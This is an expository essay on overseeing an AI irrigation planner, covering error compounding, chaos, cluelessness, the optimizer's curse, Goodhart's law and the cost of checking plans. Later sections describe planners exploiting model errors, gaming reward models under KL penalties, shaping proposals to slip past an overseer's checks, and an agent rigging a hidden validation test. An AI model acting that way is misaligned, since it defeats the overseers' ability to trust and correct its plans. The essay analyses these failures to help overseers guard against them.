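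The lemma bounds the difference between a single policy's value in the model and its value in the world. If a board adopts the policy that scores best in the model, that policy's real value can fall short of the truly best policy's by up to twice the bound, since the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one adopted.

People who train AI systems with learned models often keep the simulated runs short. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the squared term as the reason some methods simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that the length of the chain is the main problem. Under the lemma's conditions, error measured as a share of the largest possible value grows only in proportion to the horizon. The note suggests that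 learned models drift in practice because of the kind of one-step errors they make. For example, if a field could end up either flooded or dry, a model might predict a half-wet field. This keeps the average error modest, but if the field is never half wet, the total variation is 1 from the first step.

### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Total variation suits questions with a few distinct answers, such as whether a well runs dry. It is too strict for quantities on a scale, such as a river's level, because the size of the error matters more for these. If a model forecasts a level of exactly 2.000 metres when the level will be 2.001, the total variation is the largest possible, even though the error is too small for a farmer to notice.

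In a *chaotic* system, small errors multiply at a steady average rate until they are as large as the system's ordinary swings. This happens even if the model's equations are perfect, because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. If the error doubles every D days, it grows from its starting size to the size that makes the forecast useless in

D × log₂(useless error / starting error) days.

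Suppose a temperature forecast starts with an error of 0.25°C, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages once the error reaches 4°C. That takes four doublings, or eight days, which is the forecast's *prediction horizon*. Instruments twice as accurate would extend it to ten days, and instruments a thousand times as accurate to about 28. Forecasting 80 days ahead would require a starting error below four trillionths of a degree. The gate program can therefore prepare for a storm next week, but nobody can tell the board what the weather will be on a given day three years from now.

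If prediction errors have a constant doubling time, each halving of the initial error extends the forecast by the same number of days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the atmosphere each improvement adds less time than the last. Errors in small features grow faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread to the larger scales. As measurements improve, the remaining errors lie in ever smaller features and so grow ever faster. If the first halving of the error adds two days and each further halving adds half as much as the one before, no number of halvings can add more than four days. Many meteorologists reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this finite limit, which ordinary chaos does not have.

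People usually put the limit of skillful weather forecasts at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces that figure to Charney and colleagues, who found in 1966 that errors in an early global model doubled every five days. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reached a similar estimate. They calculated that cutting the starting errors of current forecasts tenfold would extend skillful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

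### What AI weather models add

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, and they now beat the best physics-based models on many standard measures. Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit on weather forecasting. For 732 forecasts starting at different times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until each forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, and they cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 of these forecasts, which had longer adjustment periods, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill remained at 33 days.

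Nobody could do this in advance, because the method requires data on the weather it is predicting. The adjustments also partly made up for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. They still think the large-scale atmosphere may be predictable for a month, since the forecasts followed real weather and not a simulation of it. In their view, small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on larger scales.

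Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They find that AI weather models are chaotic but lack Lorenz's butterfly effect, and they attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast events. A model trained on such data learns how those events affect large-scale weather on average, but not how quickly they amplify errors. As a result, it forecasts large-scale weather better than a more faithful model of the atmosphere would.

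Pangu-Weather has four versions, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. To make a longer forecast, each version feeds its predictions back into itself. The 24-hour version had useful skill for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version showed something much closer to the butterfly effect, but its skill lasted only 2.0 days. It also makes 24 times as many predictions per day, each with its own error, so the shorter steps alone might explain part of the loss. To separate the causes, researchers used a toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models that took the shortest steps but were given only the slow variables still behaved much like the 24-hour version. The butterfly effect appeared in full only when models with the shortest steps also included the fast variables, and forecasts of the slow variables then became about seven times worse.

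The same team trained AI models to predict past weather from present weather. One model had skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting backwards should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past, and small errors grow very quickly when anyone runs the physical equations in reverse. These models have learned a world that is smoother and more reversible than the real one.

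One way to check a plan is to run a model many times from slightly different starting points. If the model lacks the processes that amplify small errors, the runs will agree too closely and the forecast will look safer than it is. Even AI models designed to represent uncertainty have this weakness. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent ones and found that errors spread to larger scales, as they should, but the smallest errors grew too slowly at the start. If the water board slightly changed the planner's inputs and saw little change in the results, it would still need to check whether the model had learned from data detailed enough to show a change.

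### When errors shrink or average out

The bounds describe the worst case, and many systems behave far better. An error accumulates only if the system preserves it, as happens when wells fail permanently. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, gives an example in which an initial difference fades instead. One coin lands heads 98% of the time and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone starts with one coin and switches to the other whenever the coin in use lands on its less likely side. On the first toss, the choice of coin changes the chance of heads by 96 percentage points. By the hundredth toss, the chance of heads is a little under 51% if the first coin was the one that favours heads, and a little over 49% if it was the other.

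Damping of this kind also limits a model's errors. Suppose that each month the valley shrinks any existing difference between the forecast and the truth, measured in total variation, to 90% of its size, while the model adds a new error of at most 0.01. The total error then stays at or below 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.1, however long the forecast runs. Without damping, the limit after 100 months was 0.63. A wet winter that refills the wells has this effect because it erases the model's errors about the previous summer. Measuring the wells and correcting the model along the way also limits the error.

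Averages can also be predictable when details are not. Nobody can forecast the river's level on a particular day ten years from now, but its average summer flow may vary little from decade to decade. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI climate models trained on coarse data, which lacks small-scale detail, can closely reproduce the long-run statistics of detailed simulations. A forecast of averages would be enough for most of what the board wants to know, such as the typical harvest or the usual depth of the wells.

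But the board is asking about averages after it has changed the valley. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also cite work on simplified systems in which data-driven models with missing variables failed to predict how the system would respond to a change imposed from outside. A model with no link between canals and wells could therefore match the wells' past average depth and still predict the wrong average from the first year after the canals are lined, long before chaos or accumulated error mattered.

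### Effects beyond the horizon

Some effects of a plan lie beyond any horizon. New canals change where people work and whom they meet, and therefore which children are born. Those children will do things that nobody can forecast, as will their descendants. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that such effects refute *consequentialism*, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and supposes that she was an ancestor of Hitler. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out the argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

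1. Acts that affect who is born usually have massive effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts do this, and a great many trivial acts lead to others that do.
3. So the foreseeable effects of these acts are a tiny part of their actual effects.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether such acts are right.
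6. Hitler's launching of the Holocaust greatly affected who was born. If consequentialism is true, people can therefore hardly tell whether it was wrong.
7. People can tell that it was wrong.
8. So consequentialism is false.

Shiller disputes that the effects are so massive. If the world contains genuinely random events, an act changes the odds of many futures rather than selecting one. Putting the three of diamonds on top of a deck doesn't change the odds of drawing it after a fair shuffle, and two thousand years of chance events may shuffle history in the same way. Sparing the woman made Hitler's birth possible, but it may barely have changed the odds that some similar dictator would arise. This reply holds only if chance is part of the laws of nature, which Shiller accepts is uncertain. It also applies only to acts that start no lasting trend, and an irrigation scheme might well start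 one.

Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains why an act's unknown good and bad effects almost certainly don't cancel out in fact, contrary to another reply. If an act has 10,000 unknown effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their sum will on average be about 80 units away from zero. This typical distance grows with the number of effects, so the unknown effects can easily outweigh the benefit that prompted the act.

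According to Greaves, these effects can cancel in *expected* value, which is the average of their possible values weighted by probability. Suppose the board must choose between starting work on a Monday or a Tuesday. Starting on Monday might lead to a tyrant in the next century, but it is just as plausible that starting on Tuesday would. If the board gives both possibilities the same probability, they make no difference to its choice. It can then decide based on the effects it can foresee, as long as decisions should be judged by their expected consequences rather than their actual ones.

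This reasoning depends on a *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours one over another. Lenman rejects the principle, and its unrestricted form leads to contradictions. Suppose someone draws a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the books' colours. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be correct, because the statistics behind medical trials rely on one. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently, but argues that rejecting it would mean rejecting practical reasoning as a whole.

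### Complex cluelessness

The Monday and Tuesday stories mirror each other, and Greaves calls this harmless kind of ignorance *simple cluelessness*. She finds *complex cluelessness* more troubling. It arises when there is some reason to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to tend to be much better, some reason to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a charity that gives out bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which probably changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad. Those arguments are about different things, so they don't mirror each other as the Monday and Tuesday stories do.

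The water scheme in the valley has the same problem. Reliable water might make families richer and keep their children in school, but it might also draw thousands of newcomers to a valley whose river is shrinking. Suppose the foreseeable benefits are worth 5 million, and the long-run effects will either add 50 million or subtract 50 million. If the evidence only narrows the probability of good long-run effects to between 0.4 and 0.6, the scheme's expected value could be anywhere from −5 million to +15 million.

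Greaves considers several rules for such cases. A permissive rule allows any option unless another does better under every probability in the range, so the board could either approve or reject the scheme. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that such a rule conflicts with many of the priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A restrictive rule would forbid both options, because each does worse than the other under some probability in the range. Greaves tentatively prefers a rule under which there is no fact about whether either option is permitted, which she thinks best explains why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.

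She is less sure how much the problem matters. Governments face it whenever they raise taxes to pay for schools, and individuals face it when they choose a career, yet most people make these decisions without feeling paralysed. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, thinks that people can reduce complex cluelessness by aiming at near-term good. He thinks serious attempts to shape the distant future are prone to backfire because their effects are inherently hard to predict. If he is right, the board has better grounds for judging the next few decades of harvests than the valley's place in history.

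### Outcomes nobody has thought of

The calculation with 50 million listed the possible outcomes, but Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers outcomes that nobody has conceived of. He calls this condition *unawareness* to distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty. His argument is about people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, and a 2026 summary, also titled *Cluelessness*, divides it into three premises. The first is that, to prefer one act to another on those grounds, these people need reason to think that a far better reasoner with the same evidence would expect its total consequences to be better. The second is that they cannot say what that reasoner would conclude if their own understanding of the consequences is too coarse. The third is that their understanding is that coarse. DiGiovanni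 concludes that they have no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other, though they may still have other reasons, such as honesty or compassion.

DiGiovanni argues that people have no reason to assume unknown effects cancel exactly in expectation, because discovering one new consequence should change their beliefs about those they have yet to discover. If the board learns that the lining could dry out the wells, for example, it should also suspect other effects underground. A commenter on the summary objected that people can simply correct for a known bias. That would work if every discovery pointed in the same direction, but DiGiovanni argues that they point in different directions and that nobody knows how to combine them into one correction.

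Greaves and William MacAskill argue that unawareness is no deeper a challenge than ordinary uncertainty, since people can still make trade-offs when they lack information about the possible consequences. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are trading off. Richard Ngo objects that everyday decisions involve unknown possibilities too, and nobody concludes that people are clueless about those. DiGiovanni answers that people's understanding is too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. He thinks their understanding of the good of the whole universe is far too coarse, because they understand the mechanisms much less well than in everyday decisions and have often found new considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions.

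The threshold is hard to locate precisely, but the water board can still use it as a test. The board can write down several plausible accounts of what it may have missed underground and check whether, under each one, the scheme still looks better than leaving the canals alone. If the answer varies between accounts, the forecast of higher yields is not enough to decide whether to go ahead, and the board has a reason to pay for the test drilling.

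## Why the plan that looks best is likely to be misjudged

The AI system may have compared hundreds of irrigation schemes before it proposed the weir and the lined canals. A scheme can have the best forecast because it is good, because the model overestimates it, or both. Choosing the best forecast therefore favors overestimated schemes, so the board should expect the proposed scheme to do worse than its forecast, even if the model doesn't overestimate schemes on average.

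### The optimizer's curse

Suppose the system compares 100 schemes, each of which would really be worth 10 million to the valley. (All the valley's numbers in this section are illustrative.) The system's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 million. The system proposes the scheme with the highest estimate. That estimate will be about 15 million on average, but the scheme will still be worth only 10 million when the board approves it.

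Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is unbiased before the choice, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because the highest estimate tends to include a large error in its favour. If the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, the average excess is 0.85 standard deviations with 3 options, about 1.5 with 10, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000.

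The chosen option is overestimated by less when one option is clearly better, since that option can be chosen without an error in its favor. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation gives figures for three options. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, those figures are 0.07 and 98%.

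Auctions have a similar problem, the *winner's curse*, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review that gives several examples. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

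Choosing the highest estimate can still be the right decision. Andrew Gelman, in a 2026 post also called *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the fault lies in the optimistic estimate and not in the choice. Suppose the valley's schemes do differ, with true values spread around 10 million with a standard deviation of 1 million, and errors of 2 million as before. Then the winner does better, on average, when the system compares more schemes:

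| Schemes compared | Average estimate for the winner (millions) | Average true value of the winner (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 11.4 |

The estimate rises five times as fast as the true value. The model has not changed, but it predicts less accurately what the board will get from the winning plan.

The choice itself is biased when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose again that all 100 schemes are equally good, but that typical errors are 1 million for 50 familiar schemes and 3 million for 50 unfamiliar ones. The best-looking familiar scheme will seem about 2 million better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar one almost 7 million better. An unfamiliar scheme will therefore look best nearly every time, so the comparison favours the schemes whose results the model predicts least accurately.

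A board that approves only schemes that look profitable can produce a similar bias, even if it never compares schemes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates the size of the effect for AI systems that modify themselves and keep only the changes that score well. If we apply the same calculation to the valley, a scheme that would lose 2 million will look profitable about 16% of the time when the estimate has an error of 2 million. When it does look profitable, the estimate will be about 3 million too high on average.

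### Goodhart's law and the shape of the errors

The table assumed normal errors, which are rarely very large. Suppose instead that one scheme in a hundred, good or bad, contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds 50 million to its estimate. If the system compares 10 schemes, there is a 10% chance that at least one contains a blunder, in which case a scheme with a blunder will win. With 100 schemes the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. With 1,000 schemes, the system is in effect choosing among the ten or so with blunders, so the winner is worth about 10.7 million on average, no more than the winner among ten schemes without blunders.

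This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, which comes from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy and is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Here the measure is the model's estimate and the goal is the scheme's true value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect depends critically on how quickly very large gaps between the two become rare, which is described by the tail of the gap's distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

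Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider what happens if someone keeps raising the score an option needs to be accepted. Suppose the errors in the scores are independent of the true values. If the errors have light enough tails, as normal errors do, and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, that average falls back to the average of all the options, which is no better than choosing at random.

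The difference is large even at moderate scores. Suppose true values have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 million. If the errors do too, a scheme that scores 10 million above average can be expected to be worth 5 million more than average. If instead the chance of an error larger than x falls only in proportion to 1/x², a scheme with that score can be expected to be worth only about 0.3 million more than average. For a score of 30 million above average, the expected gain falls to about 0.1 million, because such a high score is almost certainly due to an error.

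Errors may also depend on the true values. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) find that the basic result still holds when both are normally distributed and the true values vary more than the errors. The score becomes useless for ranking the highest-scoring options, but their true value still rises with the threshold, so the effect is benign. They also construct a heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In that example, raising the threshold drives the true value down to its minimum, which is the strong form of the law. The valley would resemble this example if the model most overestimated the schemes that did the most damage to the groundwater.

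Nobody knows in advance which kind of errors a planner's model makes. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that score an AI system's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests the errors were too. But Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of true quality, and that future reward models may have heavier tails.

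### Planners that exploit their models

Machine-learning researchers call it *model exploitation* when a planner or policy does well in a learned model by taking advantage of the model's mistakes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the term to papers from 2018 and 2019, and notes that researchers described the problem as early as 1996. Recent experiments have measured it closely.

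Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that search for actions leading to a goal shown in an image. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that its world model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. In one task, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in another room. The researchers tested 148 versions of this task, running the current plan in a simulator after every round. The plan succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted that it would end closer and closer to the goal. By round 30, the current plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

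The predicted distance to the goal barely distinguished the failing plans from the successful ones. On this task, the planner exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner in all. Seven later failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, and the other six failed on at most 8%.

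However, more search often helps. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, examined whether planners failed because the search missed a good plan or because the model scored a bad one at least as well. In a task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, the model scored a known working plan better than every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so the search had not found a good enough plan. In a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the model always scored the planner's failing choice at least as well as the known solution. A search four times larger brought real outcomes closer to the goal only in settings like the first, where the model's errors were small. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) also found that wider search and replanning during the task both raised success. In a maze, replanning raised success from 61.8% to 89.6% with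 a small search.

In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) gave a planner 4, 8 or 12 rounds for one decision, and it succeeded 9, 8 and 7 times out of 16, respectively. This is weak evidence that more planning hurts, since both of the lost successes came from the same scene.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a more general result. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that is actually better. Suppose the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, including ones that act partly at random. Unless all of those policies are equally good, a model that is not exploitable must either rank them all correctly or give them all the same value. A model can therefore make very accurate predictions and still put some policies in the wrong order.

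The theorem does not show how large the loss from such a mistake would be. The paper also gives a safe horizon, within which one policy cannot be better by more than a chosen amount in the model while the other is better by more than that amount in the world. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's one-step error is at most 0.01 in total variation, and the board will tolerate a reversal worth one unit of reward, the safe horizon is 11 steps, or 11 months if each step is a month.

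### Errors from chance, search and approval

In the example with 100 schemes, the estimates contained errors before the system compared them, and the winner's error happened to be favourable. A second team could correct for this by estimating the winner's value again from fresh data, because its errors would not systematically favour that scheme.

A planner that improves a plan step by step keeps any change that raises the model's estimate of the plan's quality, whether the change improves the plan or only makes the model more wrong about it. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one unchanged model of a simulated robot in a maze to compare recorded plans with searched ones. From 300 starting points, they ran eight action sequences taken from the training data and eight produced by a long search. The model underestimated how far the robot would end from the goal by an average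 of 1.9 units for the recorded sequences and 17.4 for the searched ones. It picked the best of the eight recorded sequences 27% of the time, but did no better than chance on the searched ones. In a related test, the first 10 steps of search brought the robot closer to the goal, and the next 80 brought no further improvement.

A model's accuracy on ordinary plans is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy on plans found by a search. Even if the planner's forecasts for existing canals had been accurate to within 5%, the water board could not assume the same accuracy for a scheme the planner had revised thousands of times.

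The planner may also shape its plans to pass the board's check, and can then exploit errors in the board's model as well as its own. It can do this without intending to deceive. Suppose the board rejects nine proposals because they mention an effect on groundwater, and approves a tenth because it mentions none. The tenth may do as much damage as the others, and a planner trained on the board's decisions would learn to write more proposals like it. Flaws would then tend to remain where the board checks least, which makes them harder to find.

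*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes how an overseer's feedback can make a model worse. In its example, a person compares two imagined routes through a maze, one of which takes three steps instead of seven because it passes through a wall. A person asked which route is better may choose the shortcut and so reinforce the model's mistake, but a person asked which is more realistic can reject it. In an experiment, training a maze model on 1,600 judgements of realism, supplied by a program rather than a person, raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. The board's engineer could similarly judge whether the predicted water flows were plausible before seeing the predicted harvests.

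### Shrinking the winner's estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards what such schemes are usually worth. If the true values and the errors are both normal, the adjusted estimate is

μ + b(y − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here y is the original estimate, μ is the average true value of schemes of this kind, τ is the standard deviation of their true values, and s is the standard deviation of the error. The noisier the estimate, the more the correction pulls it toward the average. *SAGE* (2026), which improves the instructions people give to language models, applies this correction to its measured gain of 29.4% because it had picked the best of several noisy results at each stage.

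In the earlier table, τ was 1 million and s was 2 million, so b = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. The winner among 100 schemes had an average estimate of 15.6 million, which the correction shrinks to 10 + 0.2 × 5.6 = 11.1 million. This equals the winner's average true value, so the correction removes the bias.

Shrinking the estimates can also change the decision. Suppose a familiar scheme is estimated at 13 million with an error of 1 million, and an unfamiliar one at 16 million with an error of 3 million. The familiar scheme's estimate has b = 0.5 and shrinks to 11.5 million. The unfamiliar scheme's estimate has b = 0.1 and shrinks to 10.6 million, so the board should prefer the familiar scheme.

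But the board has to estimate τ and s. If it thinks τ is 2 million when it is 1 million, it will shrink the 15.6 million only to 12.8 million, which is 1.7 million too high. The formula also handles blunders badly, because it assumes that errors are normally distributed. If a blunder added 50 million to one scheme's estimate, the formula would shrink that excess only to 10 million, and the scheme would still win. A board that allowed for heavy-tailed errors would discount the most extreme estimates almost entirely.

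In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the model's overestimate was nine times greater for plans found by search than for recorded ones, so a value of s based on recorded plans would have been far too small. Shrinkage also doesn't correct an error that all the schemes share. If the model ignores the wells, and every scheme would lower them by the same amount, every estimate is too high by the same amount. The ranking is unaffected, but the board may still approve a scheme when leaving the canals alone would have been better.

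### Searching less

The board could also limit how much the planner searches. In Tian and colleagues' door task, stopping after 11 rounds instead of 30 would have raised success from 39% to 56%, but they knew this only because they had run every plan in a simulator. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) proposes choosing the limit in advance by testing smaller searches on practice tasks and accepting one that performs nearly as well as the full search. That works for a robot that repeats similar tasks, but the board can't do practice runs on a valley.

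Another option is to keep the search close to plans that people already know. *Back on Track* (2026) samples actions near those of an existing policy, and reports that this reduces exploitation of the model without eliminating it. Kwa and colleagues show why such limits can fail. Language-model developers often penalise a system for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a system can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally produce an output whose score is far too high. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high for almost no penalty, while its real performance does not improve. Some proposals have the planner sample from ordinary plans instead of choosing the one with the highest score.

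All these limits make the search smaller, so it may miss good plans, as in most of the block-pushing failures. Tian and colleagues kept the full search and added a consistency check. A small separate network infers which actions would have led to the states the model predicts. If these differ from the actions in the plan, the planner lowers the plan's score. With this check, success in the door task after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, well above the best result from stopping early. The check can miss a plan whose predicted states are wrong but still consistent with its actions.

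### Keeping some criteria hidden

People who train machine-learning systems usually hold back some of their data from training. If a system does well on this *validation set*, it has probably learned something general. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, an online essay, proposes doing the same with goals. The users describe what they want in more ways than they need to, give the planner only some of the descriptions, and check its plan against the rest.

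For example, someone might ask an AI system for hot coffee on their desk in five minutes. The hidden criteria could include keeping the number of people in the house the same, making no loud noises, and using the kettle in the kitchen. A plan that fails one of these probably meets the stated goal in a way the user would not want. Similarly, the water board could ask for more water in the fields at a given cost, without telling the system its requirements for the wells, the springs and the bridge downstream.

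A commenter on the essay objected that a system which blocks harmful surprising plans will also block clever ones. Making coffee without the kettle, for example, might be fine. The essay's author replied that this problem disappears if the hidden criteria include only things people actually want. By that standard, the board's list should include the wells but not a rule that the scheme must use concrete.

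Hidden criteria also lose their value with use. If the board sends each failed plan back for revision until one passes, it is in effect training the planner on the hidden criteria. If each harmful plan has a 10% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes in ten independent attempts is about 65%. The board should treat a failure as a reason to find out what was wrong with the original goal, and write new criteria for the next attempt.

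The essay's method is also weak when the world model is wrong, because it uses the planner's own model to predict whether a plan meets the hidden criteria. If that model omits the link between canals and wells, every scheme will pass the test for the wells. The board would need a separate groundwater model or, better, results from test drilling.

The essay identifies the main flaw in validation as that a capable planner that knows about the check would look for a way past it. The essay proposes building the check into the agent's goal: "if the original goal is correctly specified, pursue it; otherwise, shut down". To find out which applies, the agent simulates a version of itself that plans for the original goal and knows nothing about validation, then tests the resulting plan against the hidden criteria. The agent must treat the result as a fact it can discover but not change, like a fact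 about the past. As a precaution, the designers make shutting down worth more to the agent than continuing, so that if the agent did rig the test, it would make the plan fail.

Another commenter doubted that the agent would leave the test alone, arguing that a useful agent must prefer some plans to others. If it ranks every pair of outcomes consistently, it cannot value a good plan and a better plan both the same as shutting down, so it has a reason to influence whether at least one of them passes. The author compared the agent to a patient who does not tamper with a medical test because the patient needs the true result to decide what to do. The commenter replied that a patient wants the truth because it serves the patient's own goals, and that nobody can assume the agent wants what its users really want. The author answered that the agent's goal refers to whether the original goal was correct,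 so the agent does need the true result.

They did not settle the question, and the author concedes that it could be very difficult to get an advanced AI system to treat the answer as something it cannot influence. The simpler version, in which people withhold the criteria and run the test themselves, avoids that difficulty only as long as the planner cannot work out what they are testing for. A water board that publishes its minutes may find it hard to keep the planner from working this out.

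## Whether checking a plan is easier than making one

The water board has one engineer and cannot compare a thousand schemes itself. It can oversee the planner only if checking a scheme takes much less work than designing one. Many people expect this because some puzzles have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

### Puzzles with solutions that are easy to check

Suppose each of the valley's 300 farms needs one watering day a week, and farms that share a ditch must have different days. (The valley's numbers in this section are illustrative.) There are 7^300 possible timetables, a number with 254 digits, and nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid timetable for every problem of this kind. But anyone can check a finished timetable by confirming that each pair of farms sharing a ditch has different days.

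Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with the size of the question. The class *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. For a question of size 100, a method whose number of steps is the square of the size takes 10,000 steps, while a method whose steps double with each added unit of size takes about 10^30.

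*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there a valid timetable?" is in NP, because a valid timetable is the proof. *coNP* is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. "Does every possible timetable break the rules?" is in coNP, because one valid timetable proves that the answer is no. The hardest problems in a class are called *complete* for it, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for the whole class. Deciding whether a valid timetable exists is NP-complete.

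Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. But NP is defined to include only problems whose answers are easy to check, and whether a plan is easy to check depends on what the checker knows.

### How the cost of checking rises

In the simplest case, the engineer has a correct model, knows the exact state of the valley, and each action has only one possible effect. The engineer can then simulate the plan by applying the first action to the starting state, the second action to the result, and so on. Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo show in *Computational Complexity of Planning with Temporal Goals* that this check takes polynomial time, even when the goal covers the whole course of the plan, such as keeping the water level in the wells above the pumps at all times. Finding a reasonably short plan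 is NP-complete, so in this case checking a plan is easier than making one, assuming P ≠ NP.

Checking becomes much harder if the board also wants a guarantee about what could happen, such as that at every stage, whatever anyone did next, there would still be some way to refill the wells. The engineer would then have to examine futures that would not occur if the plan were followed. Baral and colleagues prove that checking goals of this general type is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP and coNP. If the goal concerns only a fixed number of steps away from the plan, such as one mistake and one correction, checking takes polynomial time again.

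Now suppose the engineer does not know which of 40 buried culverts are blocked. The valley could be in any of 2^40 states, about a trillion, and the plan has to work in all of them. Researchers call the search for such a plan *conformant planning*. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) gives the example of disarming a bomb by dunking it in a toilet that may be clogged. Flushing the toilet first unclogs it, so the plan "flush, then dunk" works either way.

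Brafman and Hoffmann prove in *Conformant Planning via Heuristic Forward Search* that checking whether a plan works from every possible starting state is coNP-complete. Anyone can show that a plan can fail by simulating it from a starting state where it does. There is no known general way to give a short proof that a plan always works. Their proof turns any logic puzzle into a plan with a single action, which reaches the goal if the starting state breaks one of the puzzle's rules. This plan works from every starting state exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so checking even a one-step plan can be as hard as any problem in coNP.

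According to *Answer Set Planning*, finding a short conformant plan belongs to a still higher complexity class. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) attributes the extra difficulty to checking, which stays hard even for short plans. But these results describe the worst case. Brafman and Hoffmann's program uses a solver for logic puzzles to do the check, which worked well on their test problems because the effects of actions did not interact in complicated ways. If the 40 culverts serve 40 separate fields, the engineer can check them one at a time instead of considering a trillion combinations.

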